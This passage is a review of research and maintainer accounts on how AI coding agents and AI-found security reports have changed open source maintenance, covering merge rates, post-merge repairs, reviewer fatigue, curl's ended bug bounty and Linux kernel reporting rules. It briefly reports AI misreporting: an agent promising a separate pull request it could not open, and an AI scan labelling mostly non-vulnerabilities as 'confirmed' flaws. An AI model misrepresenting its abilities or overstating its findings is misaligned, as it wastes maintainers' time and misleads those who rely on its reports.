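Studies of acceptance rates avoid this problem by counting every pull request with a detectable agent, whether or not anybody complained. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) draws on 349,156 pull requests from January 2025 to May 2026 that changed infrastructure code, the files that tell cloud services which servers, networks and permissions to set up. Agents count as "disclosed" if they opened the pull request from their own account or signed its description, and as "silent" if they left traces only in the commits of a pull request that somebody else opened. The table leaves out conventional bots, which mostly update dependencies.

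| Author | Pull requests | Median lines changed | Share merged | Against humans in the same project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 199,343 | 71 | 78.9% | n/a |
| Silent agent | 27,842 | 302 | 87.4% | 4.0 points lower |
| Disclosed agent | 10,779 | 247 | 76.3% | 10.4 points lower |

Silent agents have the highest merge rate overall, but within the same project their pull requests are merged less often than those from humans. Their overall rate is high because people mostly use them in projects with high merge rates. Projects with silent-agent pull requests merged 86.2% of their human ones, compared with 75.6% in other projects. The within-project comparison is fairer because it accounts for this difference and also adjusts for the size of the change.

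The reason disclosed agents trail by more is less clear. The type of change doesn't explain it. Reviewers may be harsher when they can see that an agent wrote the code, or people may check an agent's work less carefully when they let it open the pull request itself. Projects merged 86.6% of the pull requests containing work by GitHub's Copilot when a developer submitted its commits, and 70.3% when Copilot opened the pull request. That difference fits both explanations. The merge rate for Anthropic's Claude was about the same whether or not anybody disclosed its use, so the label alone probably doesn't put reviewers off.

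Acceptance rates also vary greatly between agents. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) studied 9,428 agent-written pull requests in 489 popular Python projects, with data up to November 2025. The estimated merge rates, adjusted for differences between projects, were 84.3% for Claude Code, 73.5% for OpenAI's Codex, 63.9% for Cursor, 59.6% for Copilot and 43.0% for Devin. Human-written pull requests in these projects had an unadjusted merge rate of about 85%.

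A single merge rate for "AI agents" depends heavily on which agents are in the sample. In *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026), pull requests with a co-author signature had a merge rate 21.8 percentage points lower than those without one. Codex had written half the pull requests and rarely left a signature. With Codex removed from the data, pull requests with a signature had a merge rate 23.7 points higher than those without one.

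A project's history with agents matters just as much. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' attempts to make software run faster, found that projects that had merged at most 40% of earlier agent pull requests accepted 33% of these changes, while projects that had merged more than 90% accepted 84%. Projects new to a particular agent accepted 37% of its changes, and those that had merged at least 20 of its pull requests accepted 70%. This may be because maintainers learn how to get good work out of an agent, or because people keep using agents on projects that accept their work.

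Reports from the most important projects are fairly positive. In the million or so repositories that AI World examined, projects rejected a smaller share of contributions as agents' share of the work grew. AI World concludes that agents' pull requests aren't necessarily of lower quality.

However, a merge doesn't always mean that a reviewer approved the code. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) looked at pull requests from people with no public link to the project, on the assumption that somebody else would have to accept them. In most cases, the person who opened the pull request had also merged it. Many of these apparent outsiders had merge rights that weren't visible because GitHub's public records don't show private memberships or permissions. High acceptance rates may therefore partly reflect people approving their own agents' output.

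Failure to merge is an equally poor guide to quality. Barrak and colleagues read the records of 60 unmerged agent pull requests, chosen from the types of change where agents did worst. They found no reason for the closure in 27 cases, and in 12 somebody had replaced the pull request with another. Only four closures were explicitly about an agent having done the work.

A lot of agents' work never appears in a pull request, and code that developers commit directly may never be read by anyone else. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for several kinds of trace left by agents. They found that, for December 2024 to July 2025, a large collection of agent-written pull requests missed 79% of the projects where Claude Code had visibly written commits. In projects with at least one AI-attributed commit, the share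 of such commits, excluding bots, rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026.

None of these studies separately measures unsolicited pull requests from strangers' agents, the case that concerns volunteers most. The closest figure is Afroz and colleagues' implied merge rate of about 41% for one-time contributors in 2025, which covers contributions made with or without AI.

### What happens to agents' code after it is merged

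Developers often find faults only after code is merged. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked each line of code added to 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026 until a later commit changed or deleted it. Developers changed agent-written and human-written lines at similar rates overall, but changed agent-written lines to fix faults at a 46% higher rate. Agents' commits also introduced more security weaknesses.

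Xia and Miller found that agent-written code needed roughly 6% more maintenance for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of changes a project merged without review. This is only a correlation, and projects that skip review may be careless in other ways too. It is still some of the best available evidence that review makes a difference to agents' code.

Agents compare better with humans on other measures. Khosravani and Mockus report that projects reverted (undid) 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of human ones, but reverted a larger share of commits from another agent, OpenHands, than from humans. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with the same number from humans, and found that agents were no more likely to introduce bugs. Barrak and colleagues compared agent and human pull requests for infrastructure code, matched by project and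 period. Agents introduced at least one setting that tends to waste computing resources in 10.4% of cases, and humans in 10.3%.

These studies disagree partly because they counted different things. Reverting a change is drastic and rare, and developers normally fix a fault by editing a few lines. Xia and Miller's method detects those edits, which a count of reverts misses, so their result is probably the better guide to how much repair agents' code needs. But it is an average over a year in which the agents changed a great deal, and it covers only projects where agents contributed regularly.

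*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found that humans made 87.7% of the commits that later modified agents' code. Unless the contributor stays around, the maintainer does this work.

### A maintainer who is glad of the change

Miguel de Icaza (2026) gives a much more positive account in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*. SwiftTerm is a seven-year-old library that other programs use to display a text terminal. De Icaza estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives involve AI in some way.

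He first saw AI-written fixes in forks, the copies of a project that other people make to work on. The fixes treated symptoms and reflected a misunderstanding of the system. In one fork, somebody had apparently set an agent to work through all of SwiftTerm's open issues, and none of the agent's fixes were worth merging. Over the past year, he writes, AI fixes went from plain wrong to "pretty much landing in the right ballpark".

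De Icaza is grateful for these patches because users used to report a bug and leave him to fix it if he found a free evening. The traditional reply, "patches welcome", was only half serious, since hardly anyone would learn an unfamiliar codebase to fix one annoyance. Now users send a patch, and even if it needs work, he sees it as proof that somebody ran into a real problem and cared enough to look for a solution.

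He also complains about the "Promptsplainer," his word for a contributor who trusts a chatbot's confident explanation over the maintainer's experience, then pastes the maintainer's review comments into the chat and sends back whatever comes out. He writes that meeting one even occasionally can fill a maintainer with rage.

This is one person's estimate from one project, and "involves AI" covers everything from an expert's carefully checked patch to an agent's unread output. SwiftTerm and Transformers may also attract different sorts of contributors. People who fix a terminal library probably need it for a program of their own, whereas people may contribute to a famous project to improve their CVs. Several of the complaints that Afroz and colleagues collected are about contributors who want merged pull requests on their profiles to impress employers. Nobody seems to have tested whether these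 different motives explain why some projects attract so much more slop than others.

De Icaza's satisfaction also depends on work he does himself. Before reading a patch closely, he runs it through AI review tools from Anthropic and OpenAI, which he pays for himself. They routinely find design flaws and broken compatibility that would take him hours to trace by hand, so the patches he likes are often far from ready when they arrive. If a contributor sends a fix for a critical bug and then disappears, he may clean up the code and merge it.

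## What does the extra reviewing do to maintainers' attention and judgement?

Maintainers have more to review than they used to, and many say it exhausts them. There is much weaker evidence that they miss more faults as a result. An overloaded maintainer can instead take longer over each decision or reject more contributions, and neither lets a bad change through.

### How much more there is to review

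Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people in 31 countries who had experience reviewing code, and published the results in two papers, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* and *Plausible Is Not Enough*. They recruited reviewers from projects where agents had opened pull requests, from other established open source projects, and through LinkedIn. About half the respondents had reviewed more than 40 AI-generated pull requests. Since such pull requests became common, 77.8% of respondents had seen the number needing review rise, and 57.7% called the rise moderate or significant.

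This doesn't contradict the 7% increase that Afroz and colleagues estimated for popular projects in 2025. The survey counts the people who noticed a rise, and even a fairly small rise would be noticeable if it affected most projects. The survey is also more recent, and its respondents were not a random sample of reviewers.

Each pull request may take more work too. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, collected 278,790 review conversations from 300 GitHub projects, each about a particular block of changed code. When a person started the review, conversations averaged 1.76 comments on human-written code and 11.8% more on agents' code, or about one extra comment in every five conversations. These counts include the agents' own replies, and the figure for agents' code comes from only 6,519 of the conversations.

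Some cases are more maddening than the average indicates. In one project, a reviewer asked an agent to move some of its changes into a separate pull request. The agent promised to do so, but it had no way to open one. During the 16-turn exchange, the reviewer complained that the agent should have mentioned this limit before making the offer.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from agents in repositories with at least 100 stars, and found no recorded review for 61.4%. Most of the rest had comments only from AI reviewers, so 84.0% of all the pull requests showed no sign of a person taking part.

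That figure is less alarming compared with the one for human-written code. In repositories that had both kinds of pull request, people visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of pull requests from agents and 30.8% of those from humans. A maintainer can also read a change and merge it without commenting, so a lack of comments doesn't prove that nobody looked.

The larger difference was in what people wrote. About 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as an order to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. Zhong and colleagues found that 31% of reviewers' opening comments on human-written code were attempts to understand the change, compared with 17% on agents' code. Reviewers seem to discuss changes less with agents than with people.

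### Why AI-generated code can be harder to review

Reviewers used to treat polish as a rough guide to how closely to check a patch, because tidy code, a clear description and tests took effort. An agent can now produce all three in minutes, whether or not its operator has read the result.

Developers at a large software company reported that pull requests were better described than before AI-assisted coding, but that the people submitting them were often less able to explain them. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590, asking some of them to compare reviewing now with reviewing before AI-assisted coding. While 47% said that pull requests lacked the necessary context less often than before, 20% said this happened more often. But 49% said they more often met authors who couldn't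 explain or justify a change, and 26% said they met them less often. One interviewee used to go easier on colleagues whose code generally worked, but now feels that every pull request needs as much scrutiny as an intern's.

The mistakes can also be harder to spot. In the same survey, 40% saw subtly incorrect code more often than before, and 26% saw it less often. An interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but broke the way people normally view their mail. The team noticed the new problem only after merging the fix.

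For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman and colleagues asked what makes AI-generated pull requests harder to approve than human ones. Of the 225 people who answered, 158 said they were harder. The most common reason, given by 40.5% of the 158, was that the code didn't account for the wider project, such as its earlier design decisions or components that already did the job. Just under 30% mentioned each of three other problems: code that looked right but wasn't, unclear intentions, and the lack of anyone who could answer for the change. The question assumed that there was a difficulty, so the 158 may include people who wouldn't otherwise have complained.

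Reviewers normally settle doubts by asking the contributor, but when the answer is a pasted chatbot reply of the kind de Icaza complains about, they can't learn from it why anyone wanted the change or whether a person has checked it. Lamb (2026), who helps maintain several data-processing projects, including Apache DataFusion, writes in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* that he often gets what look like unedited AI replies to his comments within minutes. He points out that he can use an AI tool himself, so a contributor who just passes messages between him and the tool only adds to his work.

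Not every AI-generated pull request is hard to review. Some of Rahman and colleagues' respondents described well-prepared ones from experienced developers that were quick to discuss. In Newman and colleagues' survey, people who said that pull request authors now ignored review comments less often slightly outnumbered those who said more often.

### The work that contributors leave to reviewers

Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work that passes to the reviewer when a pull request looks complete but leaves its purpose, scope, testing or ownership unsettled. In the invented date library from earlier, an agent's fix might pass every test without anyone having worked out which other date formats it affects. The maintainer then has to find out, and will have to look after the code if the operator disappears. Even if the fix is correct, the maintainer has done the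 contributor's share of the work. The researchers drew this idea from survey answers and didn't measure how many hours the work takes.

Most respondents had conditions for starting a review. Two thirds wanted the automated checks or tests to pass first, 56.9% wanted a clear description or statement of intent, and 41.8% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. Only 19.2% said they applied the same criteria to everyone. The most common reason for putting off or skipping a review was a vague or generic AI-written description, which 64.9% selected. About half would put off a very large change that had not been split up, or one that changed the software's behaviour without adding tests.

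Survey respondents were fairly patient with newcomers whom they suspected of sending AI output and moving on. More than half said they would ask the newcomer to show that they understood the change, and only 12.6% said they would close a pull request because it looked like unmodified AI output. Maintainers in Raskin and colleagues' study were much harsher and often closed slop without giving a reason, but they had already judged it worthless. The survey respondents may also have described how patient they would like to be rather than how patient they are.

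*Plausible Is Not Enough* put matching questions about human and AI-generated pull requests to the same people:

| Respondents who would | Human-written | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Start with high or very high trust in the code | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly because they had reasoned through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
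| Approve despite an unverified part, and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Block the change until they had resolved the doubt | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Stop reviewing if ownership was unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Respondents reported using about three kinds of check on code, whether or not it was AI-generated. For AI-generated code, they gave higher priority to running the code and inspecting its tests, and lower priority to understanding the description and writing feedback. They were also more likely to run or inspect the tests, but less likely to accept them as sufficient grounds for approval. This is reasonable if an agent also wrote the tests, since they may pass without covering the behaviour that matters. But approval then depends more on the reviewer's own reasoning, which fatigue would presumably damage first.

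These findings rely only on people's own accounts of what they do. The questions about human-written code always came first, which may have encouraged respondents to exaggerate the contrast. Both papers describe the same 239 people, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Neither separates volunteers from people who review code for a living.

### How exhausted maintainers are

Lamb used to enjoy reviewing because it improved his projects and taught him new techniques. He writes that over the past 12 months the number and size of pull requests have overwhelmed him. Some contributors have opened more than ten in a day, and established contributors often wait weeks for a response. Important long-term work on his projects has also slowed, although he attributes part of the delay to his habit of starting too many things at once.

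He used to give newcomers priority because they might stay. He now plans to favour people who actually use the software, previous contributors, pull requests that other contributors have approved, and GitHub accounts with some history. He admits that this makes it hard for newcomers to build the track record they now need to get noticed. In his case, much of the harm from overload may fall on newcomers who did nothing wrong, and the reviews he still does need not get worse.

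*When the Human Disappears* (Wasser, 2026) describes a focus group of fifteen maintainers at the EuroPython 2026 conference, run by pyOpenSci, a community that supports scientific software written in Python. The organisers had expected to hear about how long reviews take, but the maintainers talked more about loneliness and the loss of human contact. "We need to see the human on the other side", one participant said. Helping somebody get their first fix merged had been one of the rewards of the job, and it is hard to mentor an agent.

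Suspicion was part of the strain. One maintainer thought a contributor was an agent, pressed the point, and found out it was a person. Another redid bots' small fixes by hand to avoid giving an agent credit. Opinions of the tools varied widely. Some people had left the technology industry because of the strain, and others had fully adopted AI tools.

*AI-Generated Code Overwhelms Open Source Maintainers, Causing Burnout*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, similarly says that maintainers of the open source game engine Godot reported severe exhaustion and falling morale after a surge of poor AI-generated pull requests. The entry is an AI-generated summary of news coverage, so it is much weaker evidence than Lamb's own account.

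These accounts show that some maintainers are exhausted and why. They can't show how common this is, because people with strong feelings about AI are the most likely to write a blog post or spend two hours discussing it at a conference. Newman and colleagues found that 56% of 322 developers agreed that reviewing drained them more than before, while 24% disagreed. Just over half had less patience and focus for it, and 62% felt that it offered fewer chances to mentor, which fits what the maintainers said at EuroPython.

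Those developers all worked for one company, though, and only about 9% of the people invited took part. Volunteers might be better or worse off. They have no manager demanding more output and can ignore the queue for a week. However, many of them review after a day's paid work, and if they lose the pleasure of mentoring, they have no pay for reviewing to make up for it. Surveys of active reviewers also leave out anyone who has already stopped reviewing. None of these sources used a standard burnout scale or followed the same maintainers over time, so they can't show how much of the exhaustion is new. Collin described being overstretched at xz in 2022, well before agents were sending him anything.

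### Whether maintainers miss more faults

Reviewers missed many bugs even without large amounts of AI-generated code to review. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study of Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, in which 54% of reviews failed to identify bugs in changes that reviewers then approved. Any harm from extra reviewing would add to this already high rate of missed bugs.

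There are good reasons to expect some harm. *Does Order Matter?* (2026), a paper on the order in which reviewers see changed files, cites evidence that attention falls towards the end of a change and that reviews of larger pull requests are less effective. In Barrak and colleagues' data, agents' pull requests were typically much larger than humans'. *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026) cites research linking slower and less effective reviews to decision fatigue and to switching between tasks. Slop pull requests are usually small, but each one still makes the maintainer switch tasks.

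In Newman and colleagues' survey, 47% of respondents said they now more often gave a less thorough review than they wanted to, and 19% said they did so less often. There was no clear change in how often pull requests were merged without a review that the respondent had wanted to give. Reviewers who feel less thorough have probably missed a fault at some point, but the survey didn't count missed faults.

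*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on behaviour. It followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests on GitHub in the first seven months of 2025. Between the first and last tenth of a person's reviews, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4% of reviews, and comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79. The typical delay before a review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Approvals of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell during the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The researchers think the most likely explanation is that people got used to agents' code and looked at it less closely.

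Reviewers may have been right to approve more of the agents' code, because all the main agents received updates during 2025 and their code may have improved. The researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of its quality. The approval rate is a share of all reviews, and one pull request can have several. If a reviewer comments twice and then approves, that counts as one approval in three reviews. Agents that needed fewer rounds of correction would therefore raise the share of approvals and lower the share of comments, even if every reviewer stayed just as careful.

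A follow-up gives some support to this more innocent reading. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) checked whether the same 400 reviewers' comments had become less informative. Their four measures included how varied the vocabulary was, how often comments referred to specific code, and whether they asked for something concrete. None declined steadily. The approval rate still rose, from 30.5% in the first half of a person's reviews to 36.6% in the second, but this is a small effect by the usual statistical standard. This doesn't rule out careless approval, because someone who has stopped reading the code may leave no comment to analyse.

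Growing approval seems at odds with what Rahman and colleagues' respondents said, which was that they were stricter with AI-generated code. Both can be true if reviewers start out wary of agents and relax with experience. At the beginning of 2025, the reviewers on GitHub approved agents' pull requests less often than human ones, but by June they approved them more often. In the survey, people who had reviewed more AI-generated pull requests had a slightly smaller gap in trust, though the link was weak. It is still unclear whether reviewers relaxed because the code was good enough to justify it.

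The closest thing to an experiment on missed faults tested the effect of difficult code, not of a heavier workload. In a study by Singh and colleagues, summarised by Rahman and colleagues, 385 developers accepted or rejected proposed code changes that varied in complexity and in whether the label named a human or an AI as the author. Developers accepted more of the incorrect changes when the code was complex, and the label made no clear difference. If that carries over to real projects, the risk in an agent's large, intricate change comes from its size and intricacy, and telling the maintainer that an agent wrote it may not help much.

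Overloaded maintainers probably do miss more faults and malicious changes to some degree, but nobody seems to have measured how large the effect is. No known experiment has increased reviewers' workload and counted what they missed, among either volunteers or paid staff.

An experiment could measure how extra reviewing affects maintainers' attention and judgement. Researchers could recruit volunteer maintainers who knew that the study was about missed faults, and give them copies of their own projects so that no faulty code could reach users. Each maintainer would review a short queue of pull requests in one session and a long queue in another, in random order. Both queues would contain a comparable set of test changes, a few with known faults and one or two that subtly weakened security. The test changes would have to be rare, because people look harder when they expect to find something.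 The researchers would count both the faults each maintainer caught and the good changes they refused, because a tired reviewer could catch every fault by rejecting everything.

An easier alternative would be to compare the length of a maintainer's real queue each week with the number of faults that developers later trace to changes merged that week. But busy weeks differ in other ways that could affect the number of faults, such as an approaching release. The experiment avoids that problem, but its sessions should take place when the maintainers normally review, which for many volunteers is in the evening.

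## How have AI-generated security reports changed the work?

Until early 2026, maintainers of projects such as curl complained that AI tools produced false security reports. Since then, most AI-assisted reports have described real defects, and maintainers complain that they receive more than they can handle. Daniel Stenberg has recorded both stages at curl on his blog, daniel.haxx.se.

### Why a security report is hard to dismiss

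Closing a pull request leaves the software as it was, so slop is fairly easy to refuse. But a security report is about code that people are already running. If a maintainer wrongly dismisses it, the hole stays open and at least one stranger knows where it is. Stenberg puts the number of curl installations at perhaps thirty billion, in phones, cars, televisions and servers, so his team can't just skim a report.

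People usually report security flaws privately so that attackers don't learn of them before they are fixed. At curl, the reports reach only "a handful of selected and trusted people", and Stenberg lists seven members of the security team. Other contributors can't help judge a private report, and researchers can't see whether someone has already reported the same flaw. If the flaw is real, the team still has to agree on its severity with the reporter, who typically rates it several degrees worse than the team does.

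A dispute over whether a bug merits a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, can last months. In December 2025 curl fixed a bug in how it checked some unusual hostnames, but decided that the risk was too remote for a CVE. The reporter appealed to MITRE, the organisation that handles such disputes. According to Stenberg, MITRE asked curl for its reasons in February, May and June 2026, got much the same answer each time, and then agreed with curl.

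### What false reports cost

For six years curl ran a bug bounty that paid people for reporting genuine vulnerabilities. Afroz and colleagues write that AI-generated reports reduced the share of valid reports from roughly one in six to one in twenty or thirty. Stenberg's own figure for 2024, 15% to 16%, agrees with the one-in-six figure. Afroz and colleagues also quote an account of seven reports arriving within 16 hours. They removed a name from the quotation, but they cite the same source on the end of curl's bounty, so the project was very probably curl.

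*Death by a thousand slops*, which Stenberg posted in July 2025, describes how such reports were exhausting the curl team. In January 2026 he announced that curl would stop paying bug bounties at the end of the month. He told etn.se, in *cURL removes bug bounties*, that the project had to slow the flood "in order not to drown". According to the project's notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the bounty had given people too strong an incentive to make up problems.

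An example with invented numbers shows how the fall in the share of valid reports affects a volunteer. Suppose that assessing any report takes two hours, and that fixing and announcing a real flaw takes another ten. If one report in *n* is valid, each flaw fixed takes 2*n* + 10 hours. At one in six, the volunteer spends 22 hours per flaw. At one in twenty-five, they spend 60 hours, 48 of them on invalid reports. Each fix now takes nearly three times as much spare time, though the flaw itself is no harder to fix. If three people assess every report, as a careful team might want, the totals are 46 and 160 hours.

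### When most reports became useful

After ending the bounty, curl took reports through GitHub for a month, found GitHub unsuitable, and returned on 1 March to HackerOne, a platform for reporting vulnerabilities privately, still without paying for reports. Stenberg wrote in April that slop had not been a problem since then. The share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities was back to 15% or 16%, and many more of the rest identified ordinary bugs. Almost every reporter was using AI to some degree. But reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and by late May curl was getting more than one a day.

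Ending the bounty may have deterred people who were inventing flaws for money, but better AI tools probably explain more of the improvement. Maintainers from 27 other projects, including Firefox, Django and Wireshark, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend, and the end of curl's bounty can't explain the trend in those projects.

The Linux kernel went through a similar change. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle its security reports, said in a comment quoted by Willison (2026) that the private security list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. That rose to perhaps ten a week over the following year, and the increase was AI slop. Since the start of 2026 the list had received five to ten a day, most of them correct. The team had to bring in more maintainers, which a project with only one maintainer can't easily do.

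Better reports can still mean more work in total. The table below applies the same invented hours to curl's approximate report volumes. It uses Stenberg's estimate that reports in May 2026 arrived at twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times the rate of 2024.

| Period | Reports a month | Share valid | Real flaws a month | Hours per flaw fixed | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 7 | 1 in 6 | 1.2 | 22 | 26 |
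| 2025, with slop | 15 | 1 in 25 | 0.6 | 60 | 36 |
| May 2026 | 30 | 1 in 6 | 5 | 22 | 110 |

By this estimate, each flaw takes no more work in 2026 than it did in 2024, but the monthly workload is about three times that of the slop period. The table leaves out ordinary bugs, which made up about 43% of curl's security reports for much of 2026 and also need fixing.

False reports and an excess of true ones need different remedies. A perfect filter that removed every invalid report before anyone read it would cut the work in the table's 2025 row from 36 hours a month to about 7. In May 2026 it would still leave 60 hours, because maintainers would have five real flaws to fix that month. Only more people, less work per flaw, or a decision to leave some flaws for later would reduce that load.

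### What each real flaw sets in motion

Stenberg says the hours he spends on a report go to verifying the claim, judging how serious it is, writing a patch, finding out which version introduced the bug, and writing a detailed public advisory, all while discussing it with the reporter and the rest of the team. The curl project's policy is to fix every reported vulnerability in the next release. Stenberg (2026) announced 22 vulnerabilities for the October release.

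Publishing a fix can create more work. Stenberg reports that as soon as curl announces a batch of vulnerabilities, many researchers use AI tools to look for gaps in the fixes and for similar mistakes elsewhere in the code. After each announcement, security teams around the world also have to check whether their copies of curl need updating.

By late May 2026 Stenberg was spending almost all his working days on security reports, and his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time. He also worried about his teammates. He wrote that they could, in theory, ignore the reports, but felt responsible for software they had helped put on devices everywhere.

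Yet curl is better off than most volunteer projects. Companies pay for support contracts, which have let Stenberg work on curl full time since 2019. A maintainer with a different day job would have to do the same work in the evenings and on weekends.

### A month without reports

Afroz and colleagues write that some projects have stopped accepting outside vulnerability reports, but don't name them. The clearest known case is curl, which refused all such reports from 1 July to 3 August 2026. Stenberg called the pause a "summer of bliss". Customers with support contracts still got full service, but anyone else who found a vulnerability had to wait to report it. Curl still accepted ordinary bug reports and pull requests.

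Stenberg thought the pause was possibly curl's best decision in a long while. Within days the maintainers felt relieved and went back to reviewing pull requests and working on code they had neglected. Several other projects took a break too. Before the pause, curl had learned that organisations that issue their own CVEs, as it does, must respond to some critical vulnerabilities within 72 hours. Stenberg went ahead anyway, and no emergency came up.

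No company bought a support contract because of the pause, and Stenberg concluded that commercial users weren't worried. But they may not have noticed, or may have assumed that someone would handle an emergency without pay. He also admitted in August that it was too early to know whether attackers had benefited. The pause showed that maintainers can withdraw this service without much protest, though it couldn't remove any flaws or stop researchers from saving up their reports for August.

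### Handling AI-found flaws in public

Much of the wasted work on the Linux kernel came from duplicate reports, as different people found the same bugs with the same tools. On 17 May 2026, Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, wrote that a "continued flood of AI reports" had made the security list "almost entirely unmanageable", as GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great* (2026) reports. According to *Linus Does Not Want Your AI Vibes in security@kernel.org* (2026), he complained that maintainers were wasting time forwarding reports and telling people about fixes that were already a week old.

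Torvalds's answer was to stop treating these bugs as secrets. He called AI-detected bugs "pretty much by definition not secret" in a passage quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*. The kernel's rules used to allow public reporting only for bugs that were already public or trivial to discover, for example with a scanner anyone could run. Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, as changed in May 2026, tells reporters to treat any bug found with AI assistance as public, explaining that several researchers systematically find such bugs at around the same time, often on the same day.

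Under the rules, reporters must not publish the reproducer (the program or instructions that trigger the bug). They should say that they have one and let maintainers ask for it privately. They should also keep reports short, in plain text and limited to verifiable effects, and provide a reproducer and a proposed fix that they have tested. Maintainers may ignore reports that don't meet these requirements. In *Documentation*, the patch that introduced them, Tarreau (2026) wrote that reports usually met the expected standard when the reporter had checked both the problem and the fix.

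Handling bugs publicly also removes some coordination. For a private bug, the reporter or an affected company can ask the kernel's developers to hold back a finished fix for up to seven days, or fourteen in exceptional cases, but fixes for public bugs go out immediately. *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the kernel's developers rewrote the reporting guide again for Linux 7.4. Under the new guide, AI-found bugs go through the public process with no embargo, according to *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026).

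Under the May rules, people should not take up a maintainer's time with unimportant bugs in files that one person maintains and nobody has touched for over a year, because such code probably has very few users. That is sensible for drivers for very old hardware, but it would be a poor guide to the npm registry, where many heavily used packages have a single maintainer.

Curl adopted a similar policy on 26 October, but it sorts reports by severity rather than by AI use. Researchers now report low- and medium-severity flaws in the public issue tracker and only more serious ones privately. Over 90% of recent submissions had quickly turned out to be below high severity. Stenberg doesn't expect the change to reduce the work per report, but he hopes more people will share it. He wrote, "We aim to not drown", and had used almost the same words nine months earlier about reports that were mostly false.

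Both policies give attackers earlier notice of some flaws, a drawback Stenberg acknowledges. Same-day duplicate reports are good evidence that an attacker with similar tools could find a bug, but they don't prove that an attacker has found it. A public report also alerts attackers who weren't looking. Withholding the reproducer helps only somewhat because, according to the kernel's rules, AI tools can often generate one. The case for openness is strongest for minor flaws, where a quicker fix and more helpers are probably worth the risk.

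### What the reports have fixed

Although Stenberg complains about the workload, he considers AI analysers much better than traditional ones at finding security flaws, and argues that a project that doesn't use them leaves its flaws for attackers to find. In May 2026 he wrote that scans by three AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. Probably a dozen or more of the findings were vulnerabilities serious enough for a CVE.

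That month, a scan using Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl. After several hours of checking them, the security team accepted one, of low severity. The scan also described about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false alarms.

Few of the vulnerabilities found in curl in recent years are dangerous, but AI tools have found a serious one. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher using OSS Scanner, the company's service for checking important open source projects, reported a flaw that could let a malicious server run code on the computer of someone uploading files to it. Stenberg thought a successful attack was unlikely because many conditions would have to be met at once. The curl project still rated the flaw's severity high, the first at that level since October 2023, and moved its next release earlier to ship the fix.

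Curl then joined the scanning service, and on 5 November it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. daniel.haxx.se's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 reports, 41 pointed to a real problem, though the scanner had greatly overstated how many were security flaws. Curl had recently raised its bar for calling something a vulnerability, so it might have counted more than five a few months earlier. Only one report was completely wrong, and a maintainer who merged its suggested patch without understanding it would have replaced correct code with a version containing the vulnerability the report warned about.

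Anthropic runs the scans on its own machines, but curl's maintainers have to check the results and handle the fixes. Some of the suggested patches were almost right, but more often a person had to work through the long report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still pending when Stenberg wrote about them, and he was considering leaving the programme if the findings stayed so trivial. By then curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, compared with the roughly 50 he had predicted in April.

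The kernel's numbers are larger. In September, Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* linked the record to AI bug hunting. The count doesn't show how many of those flaws could have harmed anyone. More encouragingly for maintainers, Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reported in November that one part of the kernel, BPF, had received more AI-written fixes than bug reports. A good fix saves the maintainer from writing one, but somebody still has to review it.

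The rush may also be temporary. Tarreau suspected in March that people were reporting bugs faster than developers were writing them, so the kernel's backlog of old bugs could be shrinking. By November Torvalds thought the flood of AI-prompted patches might have peaked, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). The November findings at curl were trivial, which fits a shrinking backlog, but in October Stenberg expected no relief for several months.

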